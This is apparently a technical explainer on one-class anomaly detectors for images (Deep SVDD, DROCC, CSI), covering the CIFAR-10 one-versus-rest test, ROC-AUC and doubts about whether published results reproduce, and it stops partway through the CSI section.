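# One-class out-of-distribution detectors for images: how CSI, DROCC and related methods work, and whether their reported results reproduce

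## What a one-class detector does and how it is scored

A one-class detector is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from examples of one kind of image and must then flag images of any other kind. For example, it might train only on five thousand photographs of dogs. When it is then given photographs of anything, it should pick out the ones without a dog. Dogs are the normal class in this example, which some papers call the "in-distribution" or "inlier" class. An anomaly is any test image from outside that class.

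Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, split one-class detection into scoring and thresholding. From the training sample $S$, the detector learns a function $n_S(x)$ that gives an image $x$ a higher score the more normal it looks. A user then picks a threshold $\lambda$, accepts $x$ if $n_S(x) \geq \lambda$ and flags it otherwise. Golan and El-Yaniv study only the scoring function. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Review for One-class Classification*, complain that most of the field does the same, even though anyone who deploys a detector has to pick a threshold.

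A one-class detector trains on images of a single class, such as dogs, whereas an ordinary classifier that separates dogs from cats trains on both. According to *One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021), good features should place images of the same class close together and images of different classes apart. Dog photographs alone give direct evidence only about closeness. A network can place them as close together as possible by mapping every image, dog or not, to the same output, but then its scores can't distinguish dogs from anything else. This failure is called collapse.

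### Anomaly, novelty and out-of-distribution detection

Researchers use the names for this task inconsistently. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the detector of that name, treats out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, novelty detection and anomaly detection as the same task. Other papers distinguish between the terms, but in different ways. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives an example in which horses are the normal class, a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) bases the distinction on the training data. Novelty detection assumes a clean normal class, whereas anomaly detection allows a few unnoticed anomalies among the training examples. The survey adds that the literature uses the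 terms interchangeably. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and tries to fit it and four older problems into a single framework, because the small differences in definition cause confusion.

So the name on a paper is a poor guide, and it is safer to check the training data. Even that can take some care. The problem definition in *DROCC* (also the name of the detector) by Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) allows a small fraction of the training points to be anomalies, but their image experiments train only on the normal class.

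Which methods can work at all depends on whether the training images have class labels. Much of the OOD literature starts from a classifier trained to distinguish many labelled classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set this pattern in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into one probability per class, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Their method, which works fairly well, uses the largest probability as the score, on the grounds that a network tends to be less confident about an image unlike its training data.

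This approach does not work with a single class, because a softmax over one class always outputs 1 and so gives every image the same score. Golan and El-Yaniv likewise call ODIN, a later method in this line, inapplicable when there are no class labels. What counts as an anomaly also changes. A cat is in-distribution for a classifier trained on ten kinds of object including cats and dogs, but for a dog detector it is an anomaly, and quite a hard one to detect, since cats and dogs have a lot in common.

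A one-class method therefore has to create its own training task. Golan and El-Yaniv apply 72 combinations of flips, shifts and rotations to each normal image and train a network to recognise which one they applied. A test image scores as normal if the network recognises its alterations in the way it does for the training class. Goyal and colleagues generate artificial anomalies close to the training images and train the network to reject them. Hayashi and colleagues would permit both methods, because their rule forbids only *real* data from other classes. Under that rule they disqualified the nine highest entries on a public one-class leaderboard in April 2024, all of which had learned from other classes in some way. Hayashi and colleagues concede that somebody who just wants to catch anomalies should use whatever data helps. But a method that has learned from other classes does not belong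 in a comparison of one-class methods.

### The one-versus-rest test

Researchers rarely have a natural collection of anomalies to test on, so they make one from a labelled dataset. They usually choose CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.

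The one-versus-rest test (some papers write "one-vs-all") treats one class, say airplane, as normal. A detector trains only on that class's 5,000 training images. It then scores all 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 show airplanes and 9,000 are anomalies, and the test measures how well the scores separate the two groups. The process is repeated with a new network for each of the other nine classes, and the main reported result is the average across all ten.

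A method's "CIFAR-10 result" is thus an average over at least ten separate networks, or fifty with five repeats of each, as in Tack and colleagues' experiments. Scores also vary considerably between classes. Golan and El-Yaniv's mean is 86.0%, with scores ranging from 72.4% for cats to 95.7% for automobiles. CSI's mean is 94.3%, with scores ranging from 86.4% for cats to 99.1% for automobiles. The ten figures in the DROCC paper average about 74.2% and range from 66.7% for birds to 81.7% for airplanes.

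The test uses the labels of the other nine classes only at the end, to calculate the result. This is reasonable, but critics doubt that nine other classes of tiny photographs adequately represent the anomalies a detector would meet in use.

### ROC-AUC, the measure behind the percentages

All those percentages are values of ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Many papers write AUROC or just AUC. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen normal test image has a higher score than a randomly chosen anomaly.

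For $m$ normal images with scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and $n$ anomalies with scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, that means counting pairs:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > a_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = a_j]\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as half a success.

Suppose three normal images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two anomalies score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each normal image with each anomaly gives six pairs. The normal images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both anomalies, which makes four correct pairs. The one at 0.4 scores higher than the anomaly at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 83.3%. On CIFAR-10, the same count covers 1,000 × 9,000 = 9 million pairs for each normal class.

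The area under the curve gives the same answer. The curve plots the share of normal images accepted against the share of anomalies accepted by mistake as the threshold falls. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 accepts two of the three normal images and no anomaly. A threshold of 0.5 also accepts the anomaly scored 0.7. A threshold of 0.35 accepts all three normal images and still only one of the two anomalies. The curve has a height of 2/3 over the left half of the plot and 1 over the right half, so the area beneath it is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, or 83.3%.

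Random scores give 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and a collapsed network that gives every image the same score gets 50%, because every pair is a tie. Golan and El-Yaniv point out that the 50% baseline doesn't depend on the mix of normal images and anomalies, which is useful when anomalies outnumber normal images nine to one. Accuracy would be much less informative in such a test, since a program that flags every image is right 90% of the time. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the result.

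A ROC-AUC does not tell a user which threshold to set, or what false alarm rate comes with a useful detection rate. In the small example, catching both anomalies requires a threshold above 0.7, at which one normal image in three triggers a false alarm.

It can get much worse than that. Consider two hypothetical detectors, both with a ROC-AUC of exactly 94.3%. Detector A scores 5.7% of the normal images below every anomaly and the rest above every anomaly. Detector B scores 5.7% of the anomalies above every normal image and the rest below every normal image. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies, Detector A raises false alarms on 5.7% of normal images. Detector B needs a threshold higher than every normal score, so it raises false alarms on all of them. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, and you can't tell where from ROC-AUC alone.

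The problem is worse when anomalies are rare. If one image in a thousand is an anomaly, even Detector A raises about 57 false alarms for each anomaly. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that ROC-AUC is not ideal when one kind of input is much more common than the other, so they also reported a second measure. Another remedy, which Perera and colleagues list among the standard options, is to fix one error rate and report the other. Goyal and colleagues did this for a related task in which training includes a few known negatives. They fixed the share of negatives wrongly accepted at 3% or 5% and measured the share of wanted inputs that were still accepted. For DROCC on CIFAR-10, they report only ROC-AUC.

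### Checkpoints and the missing validation set

Someone has to decide when a neural network's training is finished. Training adjusts the network's weights, the large set of numbers that make it up, in small steps. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Golan and El-Yaniv used 128 images per step, so an epoch over 5,000 images takes 40 steps. They trained most of the rival networks for 200 epochs, or 8,000 steps. Their own method trains on 72 altered copies of each image, so three epochs take roughly as many steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training. A run of 200 epochs can produce 200 checkpoints, each a slightly different detector with its own ROC-AUC, and the last is not necessarily the best.

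In most of machine learning, researchers divide the data into a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to make choices such as when to stop training, and a test set, ideally used only once, for the final measurement. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this for a program that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They held back 5,000 training reviews and used them to decide when to stop training. This works because the held-back reviews include both kinds, as the test set does.

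Holding back 1,000 of a dog detector's 5,000 dog images can show whether unfamiliar dogs score about as high as familiar ones, but not whether cats score lower. A collapsed network, which maps every input to a single point, would pass this check because it gives every image the same score. Salehi and colleagues report that Deep SVDD, an early deep one-class method, collapses this way if training goes on for a large number of epochs. The performance of such a method can depend heavily on which checkpoint is chosen, and a validation set of only normal images might well favour the wrong one.

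Adding some cats to the validation set would fix the check, but the task would no longer be one-class. Even without training on the cats, we would be using them to choose which weights to keep, and the detector is supposed to be built without them. Using the test set to pick the best checkpoint departs further from the one-class setup and biases the reported figure upwards.

Golan and El-Yaniv tried 90 combinations of settings for one of their baselines, the one-class support vector machine (an older method that fits a boundary around the training points), and kept the one with the highest ROC-AUC. They called this an unfair advantage, since choosing that way requires examples from both inside and outside the class. The advantage went to a rival method, which makes their own method's win more believable. A win would be less believable if researchers tuned their own method this way.

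It is often hard to tell from a paper what extra help a method had. Goyal and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for validation and choose several of DROCC's settings by cross-validation, comparing candidate settings on data held back from training. They do not specify in the main text whether the validation images include anomalies. If they do, DROCC had more than normal images to guide it, and it achieved its 74.2% on a somewhat easier task than the one defined.

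### What a published figure commits its authors to

Tack and colleagues report 94.3% for CSI, meaning that networks trained by their recipe gave a random normal image a higher score than a random anomaly 94.3% of the time, averaged over ten classes and five trials. This doesn't establish that anyone who follows the recipe and measures the network at the end of training will get about the same result, though readers tend to assume it does. The small standard deviations in the CSI paper, at most 0.2 points for any class, don't establish it either, because repeated trials show only how much the result varies from run to run. If the same favourable choice goes into every run, the average can be too high even when the spread is small.

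Someone else can check a published result by running the code for a length fixed in advance and measuring the last checkpoint once. A match would be good evidence for the training recipe. A lower number is harder to interpret, because the original authors may have used anomalies to pick their checkpoint, or the re-run may have used a different network, settings or test. Reported figures vary even for an old and simple method like the one-class support vector machine. Its CIFAR-10 mean is 58.8% in the CSI paper's table and 62.0% in Golan and El-Yaniv's, while the per-class figures in the DROCC paper, which come from earlier work, average 64.8%. The version with the admitted advantage isn't the highest, so the choice of settings can't explain all of the variation. For DROCC and CSI, the questions are how much of the published figure remains when others train the network without using anomalies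 to decide when to stop, and which of these causes explains any drop.

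## Learning a boundary around the normal class: Deep SVDD and DROCC

Deep SVDD and DROCC both train a network to draw a boundary around the normal class and treat anything outside it as an anomaly. Deep SVDD is older and simpler, but its loss (the quantity that training minimizes) is lowest when the network collapses, meaning that it maps every image to the same point. Goyal and colleagues designed DROCC largely to avoid this collapse.

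### Deep SVDD

Support vector data description (SVDD) finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the training points and flags anything outside it. It works on features chosen beforehand, and good features for images are hard to choose by hand. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to learn features that make the sphere small.

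Write $\phi(x; W)$ for the output of a network with weights $W$ on an image $x$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments this output is a list of 128 numbers, or a point in 128-dimensional space. Ruff and colleagues fix a centre $c$ in that space before training and then minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W^\ell\|_F^2$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the centre and the features of the $n$ training images. The second discourages large weights by adding up the squares of all the weights in the network's $L$ layers, but it has very little influence here because $\lambda$ is only $10^{-6}$. A "soft-boundary" variant gives the sphere an explicit radius and lets a chosen share of the training points fall outside. It did slightly worse, perhaps because the training images contained no anomalies to leave out.

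A test image's anomaly score is its squared distance from the centre, $s(x) = \|\phi(x; W) - c\|^2$, so a low score means the image looks normal. The hope is that the network can map thousands of different dog images close together only by responding to what they have in common. An image of a cat lacks some of those features, so it should be mapped further from the centre.

### How Deep SVDD can collapse

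The loss doesn't depend on where the network maps images of cats. The average squared distance to $c$ can't be negative, and it is zero if the network collapses and maps every image to $c$.

Ruff and colleagues proved that some networks can easily do this, and they restricted the design to prevent it. If all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output $c_0$ for every image, so training could reach a loss of zero by setting the weights to zero and moving the centre to $c_0$. They therefore fixed the centre at the average output for the training images before Deep SVDD training starts, and made sure that it differed from $c_0$.

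Ruff and colleagues also remove all bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its result whatever the input. With a bias, a layer whose weights are all zero outputs the same constant for every image, and later layers can turn that constant into $c$. An activation function, the simple non-linear step after each layer, can cause the same problem if it levels off at a maximum. If a feature is positive for every image, a large enough weight pushes the function close to its maximum every time, and its output works as a bias. They therefore use the leaky ReLU, which has no upper or lower limit.

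These restrictions only partly prevent collapse. In a network built only from bias-free layers and leaky ReLUs, doubling every input value doubles the output, so the network can't send all inputs to the same non-zero point. But if most real photographs have a similar average brightness, a network that responds only to brightness will still give them nearly the same output. Goyal and colleagues say such restrictions are often insufficient in practice. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (Caron, García Navarro and colleagues, 2024) applies Deep SVDD to simulated particle collisions. It removes the bias terms but still warns that training can end in collapse, so it averages the scores of several networks with different output sizes.

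Removing bias terms also makes it harder for the network to learn good features. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes keeping them and also training the network to sort the training images into randomly assigned categories, which a collapsed network can't do. *DASVDD* (2021) requires the features to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, which also makes it safe to learn the centre during training. However, the weight between the two parts of its loss is hard to set. Both methods force the network to tell training images apart, but neither trains it to tell dogs from cats.

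On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD's ten ROC-AUCs average 64.8%, the same as the one-class support vector machine in the same table. Ruff and colleagues chose one of the support vector machine's settings on a tenth of the test images, which they describe as a small supervised advantage. Its 64.8% therefore benefited from anomalies, as did the 62.0% that Golan and El-Yaniv published for it. Learned features made little difference on CIFAR-10's photographs but helped on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, where Deep SVDD scored 94.8% and the support vector machine 91.3%.

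### The assumption behind DROCC

DROCC generates the anomalous examples that its training data lacks. Goyal and colleagues derive the rule for where anomalies lie from an assumption about the shape of the normal class.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions. Almost all points in that space look like static. Goyal and colleagues assume that normal images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. You can think of dog photographs as varying in a limited number of ways, such as pose or lighting, and of each way as a direction along the surface.

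DROCC also assumes that the surface is locally linear and well sampled. Locally linear means that it looks flat from close up, so ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance is a fair measure over short ranges. Well sampled means that every normal image has a training image nearby. If all these assumptions hold, a short step from a training image in almost any direction leaves the surface and lands on an anomaly.

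In a toy experiment with points on a sine wave, Deep SVDD and the one-class support vector machine drew a boundary around the whole wave, including the empty space between the peaks, while DROCC followed the curve. When the anomalies came from copies of the wave shifted up and down by 0.2, DROCC's ROC-AUC was 96.8% and Deep SVDD's was 65.9%.

### Training DROCC step by step

DROCC uses a classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ that gives a single number for each image, high for normal and low for anomalous. Its loss is the standard cross-entropy. For an output $f$, the loss is $\ell(f, 1) = \log(1 + e^{-f})$ if the correct label is "normal" and $\ell(f, -1) = \log(1 + e^{f})$ if it is "anomaly". Training looks for the weights that solve

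$$\min_\theta \; \lambda\|\theta\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i), 1) + \mu \max_{\tilde{x}_i \in N_i(r)} \ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), -1)\Big]$$

$$N_i(r) = \{\tilde{x} : r \leq \|\tilde{x} - x_i\| \leq \gamma r\}$$

The set $N_i(r)$ is a shell around the training image $x_i$, with inner radius $r$ and outer radius $\gamma r$. The inner maximization finds the point in this shell that the network wrongly scores as most normal, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to correct the mistake. The number $\mu$ sets how much the generated anomalies count relative to the real images, and $\lambda$ again discourages large weights.

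Nobody can solve this exactly, so Goyal and colleagues alternate between the two halves:

1. For the first $n_0$ batches, train on normal images only, all with the label "normal". (The CIFAR-10 script in the official code, *Deep Robust One-Class Classification* (Goyal and Jain, 2020), skips this step.)
2. For each image $x$ in a new batch, draw random noise $h$ with one value for each of the $d$ dimensions. The point $x + h$ is the first candidate for an anomaly.
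3. Calculate the loss $\ell(f_\theta(x + h), -1)$ and its gradient with respect to $h$, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Divide the gradient by its own length and move $h$ a distance $\eta$ that way. The candidate now looks slightly more normal to the network.
4. Project $h$ back into the shell. If it is shorter than $r$, stretch it to length $r$. If it is longer than $\gamma r$, shorten it to $\gamma r$. Otherwise leave it alone.
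5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been $m$ rounds.
6. Update the network's weights to reduce the joint loss, with $x$ labelled "normal" and $x + h$ labelled "anomaly". Then return to step 2 with the next batch.

In two dimensions with $r = 2$ and $\gamma = 2$, for example, the shell runs from distance 2 to distance 4. The vector $h = (0.6, 0.8)$ has length 1, which is too short, so the projection doubles it to $(1.2, 1.6)$. The vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so the projection multiplies it by 4/5 to give $(2.4, 3.2)$, which has length 4. The vector $(1.8, 2.4)$ has length 3 and stays as it is. The projection never changes the direction of $h$.

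Goyal and colleagues usually set $\gamma = 2$, but for images they set $\gamma = 1$. The shell then has no thickness, so the search can only move each generated anomaly over the surface of a sphere of radius $r$ centered on its training image.

Scoring a test image is much simpler than training. The image goes through the network once, with no noise, search or stored training images, and the output $f_\theta(x)$ is its score.

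In Goyal and Jain's code, the option `lamda` sets the weight of the generated anomalies. The paper calls this weight $\mu$ and uses $\lambda$ for a different quantity.

### Choosing the radius

Most of the difficulty in using DROCC comes from $r$. Goyal and colleagues recommend values around $\sqrt{d}/2$, about 27.7 for CIFAR-10, reasoning that random points are about $\sqrt{d}$ apart once the data are scaled to zero mean and unit variance. Two independent points would be nearer to $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, but the rule is only a rough starting point.

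If an image is at distance 27.7 from the original and the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each value moves by half a standard deviation, or about 32 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The photograph would be visibly noisy, but a person could probably still recognise the dog. At a radius of 8, each value changes by about 9 steps, which is quite faint.

Goyal and colleagues call an appropriate radius "very critical". They tested different radii on CIFAR-10 and found that results get worse when the radius is too large or too small. When it is too large, the boundary is loose and anomalies fall inside it. When it is too small, the generated anomalies are so close to the real images that the network has difficulty separating them.

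The DROCC experiments used different radii for different classes. The radius is 8 for airplanes and automobiles, 16 for trucks, 24 for dogs, and between 28 and 40 for the other six classes. The value of $\mu$ and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) also differ between classes. This is a lot of tuning for a method that is supposed to see only normal images. The loss on held-back dog images can't be used to choose the radius, because a larger radius always makes the training task easier.

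A few disabled lines in Goyal and Jain's code suggest how the tuning worked. They keep 4,000 of the normal class's images for training and build a validation set from the other 1,000 plus 9,000 training images from the outlier classes. The 4,000 and 1,000 match the paper's 80–20 split, and the validation set has the same mix of images as the test set. This doesn't prove that Goyal and Jain chose their radii this way, but I can't think of a likelier purpose for the code.

 

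Caron and colleagues disclose that they did something similar. They trained DROCC only on ordinary collisions but measured its ROC-AUC during validation on simulated signals, which are the anomalies in particle physics, and used different signals for the final test. They do not include DROCC among the methods they recommend for searches with no signals at all. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) describes a later detector with a similar distance setting and reports CIFAR-10 results with per-class tuning in a separate table, which makes it easier to see what the tuning contributes.

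### Why DROCC resists collapse

Suppose a DROCC network collapses and gives the same output $a$ for every input. Each training image then contributes $\log(1 + e^{-a}) + \mu\log(1 + e^{a})$ to the loss. With $\mu = 1$, the minimum is $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, at $a = 0$. With $\mu = 0.5$, the minimum is about 0.95. A network that separates the real images from the generated ones can bring this loss close to zero. Collapse is therefore a poor solution for DROCC, although it can minimize Deep SVDD's loss.

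This argument doesn't depend on restricting the network's design. Goyal and Jain's CIFAR-10 network still has no bias terms, because they kept the architecture close to Deep SVDD's for a fair comparison.

However, this argument shows only that the network must distinguish dogs from altered dogs, not that it must distinguish dogs from cats. A network could in principle learn to recognise the alterations, giving a low score to anything with that kind of noise and scoring every clean photograph as normal. Its training loss would be very low, but its ROC-AUC on cats would be near 50%. The search in step 3 makes this less likely because it looks for alterations that the network misses, but it doesn't rule it out. Only a test on real anomalies can show how well the network separates them from normal images.

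### Where the assumptions can fail

Some of the generated anomalies may be normal images. For example, brightening every value in a dog photograph by half a standard deviation moves it 27.7 away from the original, exactly the recommended radius, but it is still a photograph of a dog. DROCC would label it an anomaly if the search reached it. The search also moves towards images the network scores as normal, so if the network has learned what dogs look like, the search may move towards real images of dogs.

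Goyal and colleagues reply that normal images take up so little of the space that the search did not land on one in their experiments. As a precaution, they also give the generated points a lower weight, $\mu$, than the real ones. But their table of settings lists $\mu = 1$ for four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so for those classes the generated points have the same weight as the real ones.

Goyal and colleagues also simplified the shell. In the original definition, a generated anomaly must be at least $r$ away from every training image. Checking this means comparing each candidate with thousands of images at every step, so they only enforce the distance from the image that the candidate started from. If two training points lie on a line at 0 and 3, with $r = 3$ and $\gamma = 1$, the anomaly generated from the point at 0 can land exactly on the point at 3, and the network is then trained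 to label the same point both normal and anomalous. An exact hit is very unlikely in 3,072 dimensions, but the simplified method does not prevent an anomaly from landing very close to another training image. They suggest that the simplification may slow down training, and leave the stricter version to future work.

A more basic doubt is whether Euclidean distance is a useful measure of similarity between images. Goyal and colleagues' nearest-neighbour baseline is a good check. It scores a test image by its distance to the closest training image, without any learning, so it should do very well if the normal class is well sampled and distance is a good guide. On the sine wave, where both conditions hold by construction, its ROC-AUC is 100%. On CIFAR-10 it averages 59.5%, and for automobiles and trucks it is below 45%, worse than random scores. For those two classes, a random anomaly is usually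 closer to its nearest training image than a random normal test image is to its own.

This suggests that 5,000 photographs are too few to sample a class like "automobile" well, at least as measured by pixel values. The boundary DROCC learns near its training images then has to extend a long way to reach the test images, and the manifold assumption doesn't guarantee what happens there. DROCC could still work, because its network can learn features that raw distance misses.

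### DROCC's reported results

For CIFAR-10, Goyal and colleagues used LeNet, the same small network as Ruff and colleagues, with three convolutional layers (layers that detect local patterns). They added a classifier on top to produce the single output. The table gives ROC-AUC in percent, with standard deviations for DROCC. The "random negatives" column shows results for a version that skips the search and uses random points at distance $r$ as anomalies. The means are over the ten rows.

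| Normal class | Radius | Nearest neighbour | Deep SVDD | DROCC, random negatives | DROCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 8 | 69.0 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 81.7 ± 0.2 |
| Automobile | 8 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 76.7 ± 1.0 |
| Bird | 40 | 68.3 | 50.8 | 62.8 | 66.7 ± 1.0 |
| Cat | 28 | 51.3 | 59.1 | 67.3 | 67.1 ± 1.5 |
| Deer | 32 | 76.7 | 60.9 | 56.1 | 73.6 ± 2.0 |
| Dog | 24 | 50.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 74.4 ± 1.9 |
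| Frog | 36 | 72.4 | 67.7 | 74.8 | 74.4 ± 0.9 |
| Horse | 32 | 51.1 | 67.3 | 62.1 | 71.4 ± 0.2 |
| Ship | 28 | 69.1 | 75.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 ± 1.7 |
| Truck | 16 | 43.3 | 73.1 | 70.8 | 76.2 ± 0.7 |
| Mean | | 59.5 | 64.8 | 69.3 | 74.2 |

In Goyal and colleagues' comparison, DROCC has the best result on seven of the ten classes. It beats Deep SVDD on every class, by 9.4 points on average and by 20 points on airplanes. Nearest neighbour does better than DROCC on birds and deer, even though DROCC uses a trained network and a tuned radius. The one-class support vector machine is marginally ahead on frogs, with 74.7%.

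That comparison leaves out the strongest competing method of the time, by Golan and El-Yaniv, which has a mean of 86.0% and beats DROCC on every class except airplanes, though the ranking changes when the images are flipped and rotated. Goyal and colleagues argue for DROCC because it doesn't require knowing which transformations suit the data. They also applied it to medical records, brain recordings and audio, where flipping or rotating the input makes little sense.

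Random negatives alone give 69.3%, which accounts for about half of the gain over Deep SVDD. The search adds the other half, but very unevenly across classes: 17.5 points for deer, more than 8 for dogs and horses, and nothing for cats, frogs and ships.

It is hard to see how the search achieves this with the published settings. The paper's main text gives a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 or 0.01, but its table of CIFAR-10 settings lists 0.001 for nine of the ten classes. Goyal and Jain's script defaults to 50 steps, although it doesn't pass that number to the training code. Fifty steps of 0.001 can move a point by at most 0.05, and the smallest radius is 8, so the search would leave the point almost exactly where the random noise put it. That small move may still matter, because neural networks can be sensitive to tiny changes in the right direction. Or the experiments behind the table may have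 used other settings, which would make them harder to repeat.

Goyal and colleagues also tested DROCC on ImageNet-10, a set of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using 224 by 224 pixel images and a more modern network, MobileNetV2. DROCC's ROC-AUCs range from 67.5% for churches to 93.5% for parachutes and average 72.8%. Deep SVDD averages 63.3% and scores higher only on golf balls. Results vary more between runs than on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of up to 5 points. The radii they used, between 12 and 40, are far below the rule of thumb of $\sqrt{d}/2$, which gives about 194 for images of this size.

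### DROCC-LF

DROCC-LF is an extension for cases where some real negatives are available but do not cover everything the detector might meet, such as a speech system that must react to the word "Marvin" but not to "Marvelous". It adds the known negatives to the classification loss and also uses them to change how it measures distance. It weights each input dimension by how strongly that dimension affects the network's output, and updates these weights once per epoch. In one test, the detector had to accept handwritten zeros and reject both ones and zeros with half of their pixels masked. The masked zeros were absent from training. When at most 3% of negatives could be wrongly accepted, DROCC-LF accepted 99.4% of the true zeros, compared with 98.2% for a simpler combination of DROCC with known negatives and 54% for an ordinary classifier.

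## Contrasting an image with rotated copies of itself: CSI

DROCC creates its artificial anomalies at a set distance from each training image, and its results depend heavily on that distance. CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances", instead rotates every training image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the network to give the rotated copies different features from the original. A photograph of a dog turned upside down keeps its colours and textures but doesn't look like a typical photograph of a dog. On a poster about the method, Tack and colleagues call such copies "nearby, but not too nearby" outliers.

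### SimCLR: matching two views of one image

CSI is a modified form of contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar features to two altered versions of one image and dissimilar features to different images. Tack and colleagues built CSI by modifying SimCLR, a contrastive method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) described in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*.

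SimCLR takes a batch of $B$ images and makes two randomly altered copies, called views, of each one. In CSI's version, each view is a random crop covering 8% to 100% of the image, enlarged to the original size. Half of the views are mirrored left to right, 80% have altered colours and 20% are grey. One view might show a dog's head in grey and the other the whole dog with a bluish tint.

The network has two parts. An encoder $f$ turns a view into general-purpose features, and a small projection head $g$ turns those into a shorter list of numbers, $z = g(f(x))$. The loss compares these lists by their cosine similarity:

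$$\mathrm{sim}(z, z') = \frac{z \cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The norm $\|z\|$ is the length of the vector $z$. Because the formula divides by both norms, making a vector longer doesn't change its cosine similarity to anything.

A batch of $B$ images gives $2B$ views. If views $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, the loss for view $i$ is

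$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over every other view in the batch, which includes the partner $j$ and the $2(B-1)$ views of other images that serve as negatives. The loss is small when view $i$ is much more similar to its partner than to any negative. A lower temperature $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity. CSI uses $\tau = 0.5$. The full SimCLR loss averages this loss over all $2B$ views.

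Suppose a batch has two images, with two views of each. View $i$ has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, and 0.1 and −0.2 to the two negatives. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.5 and exponentiating gives $e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$, $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$. The partner's share of the total is 6.05/7.94, or 76%, so the loss is $-\log 0.76 \approx 0.27$. If all three similarities were equal, the share would be a third and the loss 1.10.

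The alterations have to be severe enough to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues point out that different crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so a network could match views by colour alone. They found the combination of cropping and colour distortion especially useful. Both also matter for one-class detection. In Tack and colleagues' experiments, plain SimCLR has a mean ROC-AUC of 87.9% on one-class CIFAR-10, which falls to 78.8% without the colour changes, 78.4% without the grey images and 55.7%, barely better than chance, without cropping.

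SimCLR can work for one-class detection even though its loss pushes every dog photograph away from every other, because in practice it separates them only partly. When Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 without labels, photographs of the same class still clustered. The training images also stayed fairly close to their nearest neighbours, while images from CIFAR-100 were further from any training image. This is probably because a network that gives similar features to different crops of one dog also gives similar features to another dog that looks much the same.

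Collapse is a poor solution here, as it is for DROCC. In a batch of 1,024 views, a collapsed network has a loss of $\log 1{,}023$, about 6.9, compared with about 4.9 for a network that matches both views of each image perfectly and puts different images at right angles.

### Counting rotated copies as different images

SimCLR trains a network to ignore the alterations used to create its views. Tack and colleagues note that including rotation among these alterations sometimes made SimCLR's features worse for classification, so they used rotated copies as negatives instead.

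Call the set of shifting transformations $\mathcal{S} = \{S_0, S_1, \dots, S_{K-1}\}$, where $S_0$ leaves the image alone. For rotation, $K = 4$. CSI's first loss is simply SimCLR's loss on an enlarged batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con-SI}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimCLR}}\Big(\bigcup_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \{S(x_1), \dots, S(x_B)\}\Big)$$

Rotation turns a batch of $B$ photographs into $4B$ instances, each treated as a separate image. SimCLR then makes two views of every instance, for $8B$ views in all. Tack and colleagues use batches of 128 photographs, which gives 512 instances and 1,024 views. Each view has one partner (the other view of the same photograph at the same rotation) and 1,022 negatives. Six of those negatives show the same photograph at a different rotation, and 1,016 show different photographs.

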